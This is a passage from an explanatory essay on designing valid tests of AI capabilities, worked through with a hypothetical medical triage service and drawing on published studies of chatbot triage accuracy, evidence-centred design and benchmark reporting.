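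A better test starts from the claim. Designers of educational tests do this with evidence-centred design, which *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) credits to Mislevy and colleagues. They state the claim, work out what evidence would support it, and only then write the questions.

### Stating the claim and its scope

"It can judge which patients need urgent care" doesn't specify which patients, what the system knows about them, or how often it may be wrong. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template for filling such gaps, in which a tester measures the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For the telephone service, the claim might become:

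*Given a nurse's notes of a call from an adult, the system can tell callers who need to see a doctor within four hours from callers who can wait. It tells fewer than 1% of urgent callers to wait, and tells fewer than 35% of the others to come in.*

The service chose 1% because its nurses do about that well, and 35% because its clinics have no room for more. The claim doesn't cover children or people who type in their own symptoms. In Bean's trial, people who typed in their own symptoms often left out information the model needed.

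Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, explain why this wording helps. They distinguish a construct, such as clinical judgment, from a criterion, which a tester can measure directly. If the claim is about the criterion the test measures, the tester mainly has to show that the cases represent what the claim covers and that the results hold where the system will be used. If the claim is about a different criterion, she also has to show that the score predicts that criterion. A claim about a construct needs the most evidence, including agreement with other measures of the same construct.

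The paper's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer such questions. To treat it as evidence of general reasoning, someone would have to show, among other things, that the score doesn't just reflect specialist knowledge.

The service's claim is about a criterion, so the service can test it without settling whether a machine has clinical judgment. Salaudeen and colleagues also want stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater, and they name medical triage as a use that needs strict conditions and independent replication. But they describe their own ratings of validity as subjective and don't say how much evidence is enough, so the service still has to choose the numbers.

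The test also needs an answer key. If three doctors decided each case from the notes alone, the test would partly measure how well the system imitates doctors. The service can instead use past calls and show the doctors what the hospital later found.

### Ruling out other ways to score well

A system without the ability could still do well on these cases by using a shortcut. For each shortcut it might use, the tester needs cases where the shortcut and the real ability lead to different answers.

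| How a system could score well without the ability | Cases that would expose it |
|---|---|
| It calls nearly everyone urgent | As many callers who can wait as callers who can't |
| It has seen the cases before | Unpublished calls from after its training |
| It reacts to alarming phrases | "Crushing chest pain" in a caller describing her father's heart attack years ago |
| It copies the caller's own level of worry | The same symptoms from a caller who says it's probably nothing |
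| It picks up clues in the notes, such as their length | Notes without the sentence that makes the case urgent |

So the tester uses 500 urgent and 500 non-urgent calls, all unpublished. She then picks 200 of them and makes one change to each. In half of these, the change reverses the right answer, and in the other half the right answer stays the same. A system that ignored the changes and repeated its original answers would get 50% of the altered cases right, because for each answer that a reversal made wrong, another would, on average, stay right.

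The changes may also make the cases harder for everyone, as replacing the right option with "none of the other answers" probably did in Bedi's medical questions. The tester therefore gives the altered cases to nurses too. Suppose the nurses get 80% right. The service decides that a system should get more than 75%.

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a real test like this and reported it in 2026 in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians wrote 60 patient descriptions, and three doctors independently placed each case on a four-level scale from non-urgent to emergency. The team gave each description to OpenAI's health chatbot under 16 different conditions. The chatbot rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall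 Short*, it also rated 65% of non-urgent cases as too urgent but did well on the two middle levels.

The chatbot recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but missed some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. One would expect this from a system that relies on familiar patterns, though a system that picks a middle level of urgency when unsure would also do badly on the most and least urgent cases. The altered conditions were more revealing. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times higher when the description played down the symptoms. If the chance of such advice had been 10%, that increase in the odds would raise it to 57%.

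The 960 answers came from 60 descriptions, so the 52% is less certain than it would be if each answer had come from a different description. The study also used written cases rather than patients. But it is good evidence against relying on that version of the chatbot to recognise emergencies.

### Fixing the pass marks in advance

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends setting the standard of evidence before testing where possible. A tester who sees the results first can usually find a standard that the system she prefers will meet. The paper also denies that any single level of accuracy is enough for every use.

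The service writes down two thresholds for each part of the claim, one for results that would support it and one for results that would refute it. A result between them means the test was too small to decide. Because the service plans to let nurses skip the cases on which the system is very confident, it also requires more than 90% of the system's answers on those cases to be right.

| What the tester counts | Supports the claim | Defeats the claim | System A | System B |
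|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent callers told to wait, of 500 | 0 or 1 | 10 or more | 12 | 1 |
| Other callers told to come in, of 500 | 156 or fewer | 194 or more | 138 | 149 |
| Altered cases right, of 200 | 161 or more | 139 or fewer | 120 (60%) | 164 (82%) |
| Right answers among those given at 95% confidence or more | Clearly above 90% | Clearly below 90% | 850 of 1,000 | 576 of 600 |

The limits allow for luck. A system that missed exactly 1% of urgent callers in the long run would miss five of the 500 on average, but it would miss none or one about 4% of the time, and ten or more about 3% of the time.

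A made dangerous errors with 12 of the urgent callers, or 2.4%, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.4% to 3.9%. B made one, or 0.2%, with an interval from 0.01% to 0.95%. A's interval is entirely above the 1% limit, and the upper end of B's is just below it. If the two systems were equally safe, a split as uneven as 12 to 1 would occur about once in 300 such tests.

A fails three of the four standards, and failing one is enough to reject the claim. It gave every answer at 95% confidence or more, so a nurse could not use its confidence to decide which cases to check. On the altered cases, it did only 10 points better than a system that ignored the changes. B meets all four standards, though it needed some luck. A system that misses one urgent caller in 500 on average would miss two or more in about a quarter of such tests and fail the first standard.

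The service didn't set a standard for whether the system could pass as a clinician, because that isn't part of the claim. The system's style might matter for a different claim, such as that nurses will follow its advice.

### How an average can rank either system first

A developer might prefer to combine all the results into one score. Suppose 80% of readers take A for a clinician and 10% take B for one. If the score is a plain average of this percentage, accuracy and performance on the altered cases, A gets 75 and B gets 59. Without the readers' judgments, A gets 72.5 and B gets 83.5. If the other two figures are weighted equally, A comes first whenever the readers' judgments make up more than about 14% of the score.

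Leaving out style doesn't solve the problem. Half the test cases were urgent, but suppose only one real caller in ten is. At the error rates in the test, A would then be right about 74.9% of the time and B about 73.2%, because A gives slightly fewer false alarms. (A system that told everyone to wait would be right 90% of the time.) The ranking depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed urgent caller:

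| False alarms that count as much as one missed urgent caller | A's loss per 1,000 callers | B's loss per 1,000 callers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 268 |
| 9 | 270 | 270 |
| 50 | 368 | 278 |

A comes first if the number is below nine, and B if it is above. Most doctors would surely choose a much higher number, but ordinary accuracy sets it at one.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* objects to averages because they can hide a serious weakness behind strength elsewhere. Separate pass marks avoid this. Choosing 1% and 35% also involved value judgments, but the service can see those numbers and argue about them.

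### Checking whether a score reflects the ability or the format

System B might have passed because it is good at choosing between two options. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes detecting such format effects by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and comparing all the correlations in a matrix.

Suppose the tester measures triage and general medical knowledge in 40 AI systems. She tests each ability once by multiple choice and once by written answers that doctors grade. The correlations here are invented. Those in brackets are between the scores on a test and the scores when the same test is repeated.

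| | Triage, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Triage, written | Knowledge, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.75 | (0.92) | | |
| Triage, written | 0.35 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.70 | (0.88) |

The two triage tests correlate at 0.35. Campbell and Fiske would first want this figure to be clearly above zero, and it is, though with 40 systems the true value could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.60. It should also exceed the correlations between tests that share neither ability nor format, which are 0.25 and 0.28, and it does so narrowly. But it should also exceed the correlations between different abilities tested in the same format, and these are 0.75 and 0.70. The scores therefore reflect the format more than the ability. (Campbell and Fiske also wanted the abilities to be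 related in the same pattern whatever the format, but checking that takes at least three abilities.)

The correlations between triage and medical knowledge are low when the test formats differ, so the 0.75 is not evidence that the two abilities nearly always go together. The scores would have mostly reflected the abilities if the two triage tests had correlated at 0.75 and the two multiple-choice tests at 0.35.

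Campbell and Fiske found this problem in many studies. In one, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on a word-association test. In a study of animals, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the researcher measured both with an activity wheel, but hunger on the wheel correlated at 0.48 with hunger in a different apparatus.

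AI researchers can rarely fill in the whole matrix, because nobody has built benchmarks for every combination of ability and format. Desai and colleagues came closest with tests of race and gender bias. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark generally agreed more than gender scores from different benchmarks did, so the test's design seems to have mattered more than the kind of bias.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) suggests an easier version for language models, in which the tester asks about the same thing directly, in different words, and in another language. Its example is a model that understands Bengali idioms when the questions are in English but fails when they are in Bengali, and it treats the success in English as an artifact. Whether it is one depends on the claim being tested. Campbell and Fiske noted that what one tester treats as a method, another can treat as the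 trait being measured, and a health service in Dhaka would regard Bengali as part of the ability.

### Saying what the score assumes

When the tester reports that System A got 85% right, she is making assumptions about what ability is. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that evaluators should state such assumptions. An average treats all questions as equally informative and mistakes as random noise. Item response theory gives more credit for hard questions. Other theories describe ability as a set of separate skills, and a question may need all of them or any one of them.

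Suppose triage takes three steps: noticing a danger sign, knowing how urgent it is, and giving advice that fits. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, will get all three right in 86% of cases. A system that is perfect at two steps and gets the third right 86% of the time will have the same score, but its developer will know which step to fix.

The ChatGPT Health study includes an example of the second kind of fault. Digital Health Insights reports that in a case of early respiratory failure, the chatbot described the danger in its explanation but told the patient to wait. The chatbot would have earned credit for that explanation on a test of medical knowledge, and an average of its triage decisions wouldn't have shown that it had described the danger.

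Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks and analysed the results under four theories. The two simplest theories mostly ranked the models in the same order. The other two differed in how they explained the models' poor film recommendations. One allowed only poor social reasoning as the cause, while the other also allowed a lack of knowledge about the world, and so gave the models much higher marks for social reasoning. Both analyses used the same answers, so the difference came entirely from the researchers' assumptions. The study shows that the choice of theory can matter, but it used small models and simple tasks, so it doesn't show how often.

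They also doubt that a model's mistakes are random. Wording, settings and earlier conversation can all shift its answers in a particular direction, and a test that words each question only once can't separate these effects from ability. They ask evaluators to report what a higher score means, what skills the tasks need, which sources of variation the test covers, and whether the conclusion would still hold under a different theory.

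### What developers report now

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public system that gathers reported scores and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports left out at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold.

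Those 181 groups are a small and probably unusual sample, and the threshold doesn't account for differences due to chance. The finding that the typical benchmark has only 10.7% of its documentation is harder to interpret, because the system had matching background records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Some of the missing information may exist in papers it didn't read.

None of the benchmark records linked to a plan registered in advance, which is where the telephone service would publish its pass marks. Some plans may exist elsewhere, but a reader of these records can't check whether anyone chose the standard before seeing the scores. Even a complete card wouldn't make a test valid. Reuel and colleagues deliberately award no grades, and System A's developer could document every setting of a test that contained no altered cases. The cards therefore work best alongside a list like Bean's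 eight recommendations, which covers test design.

### When one cheap score is enough

Developers may object that this takes too long, since they often replace a model within months. Jo and Wilson discuss a version of this objection, that benchmarks are for quick engineering decisions and an average is good enough if it tracks what developers care about. They accept that such scores are legitimate, but people often reuse them to support claims about safety or progress, and then the hidden assumptions matter.

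The test need not be expensive. If three doctors spend five minutes on each of the service's 1,200 cases, at $150 an hour, the answer key costs $45,000. If the service has 100,000 callers a year, a tenth of them urgent, A would miss about 240 urgent callers annually and B about 20. The service can reuse the cases for later models but must replace them if they leak. The matrix costs more because it needs many systems. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on powerful chips, but they released their data so that others can compare a new benchmark using a selection of the same models, at much lower cost.

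The tester can save more by starting with the cheapest test that could refute the claim. If a system gets 67 or fewer of 100 altered cases right, that is strong evidence that its true accuracy is below 75%. A system with a true accuracy of 60% would score that low about 94% of the time, so the service could probably have rejected A without paying for the other cases. Stopping early after a failure can't lead the tester to accept a bad system, although it will occasionally mean rejecting a good one.

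A single score from a quick test is enough if the claim is only about the kind of question in the test, or if a poor choice would do little harm and be easy to reverse, as when a programmer picks a model to try for an afternoon. A quick test can also replace a slow one if it has reliably predicted the slow test's results for similar systems.

An easily obtained score is more often enough to reject a claim than to establish one. If a third system got only 52% of the service's original cases right, barely better than tossing a coin, the service could reject it without testing its calibration or altering any cases. The tester would only have to check that the system had received the full notes and that the software had recorded its answers correctly.
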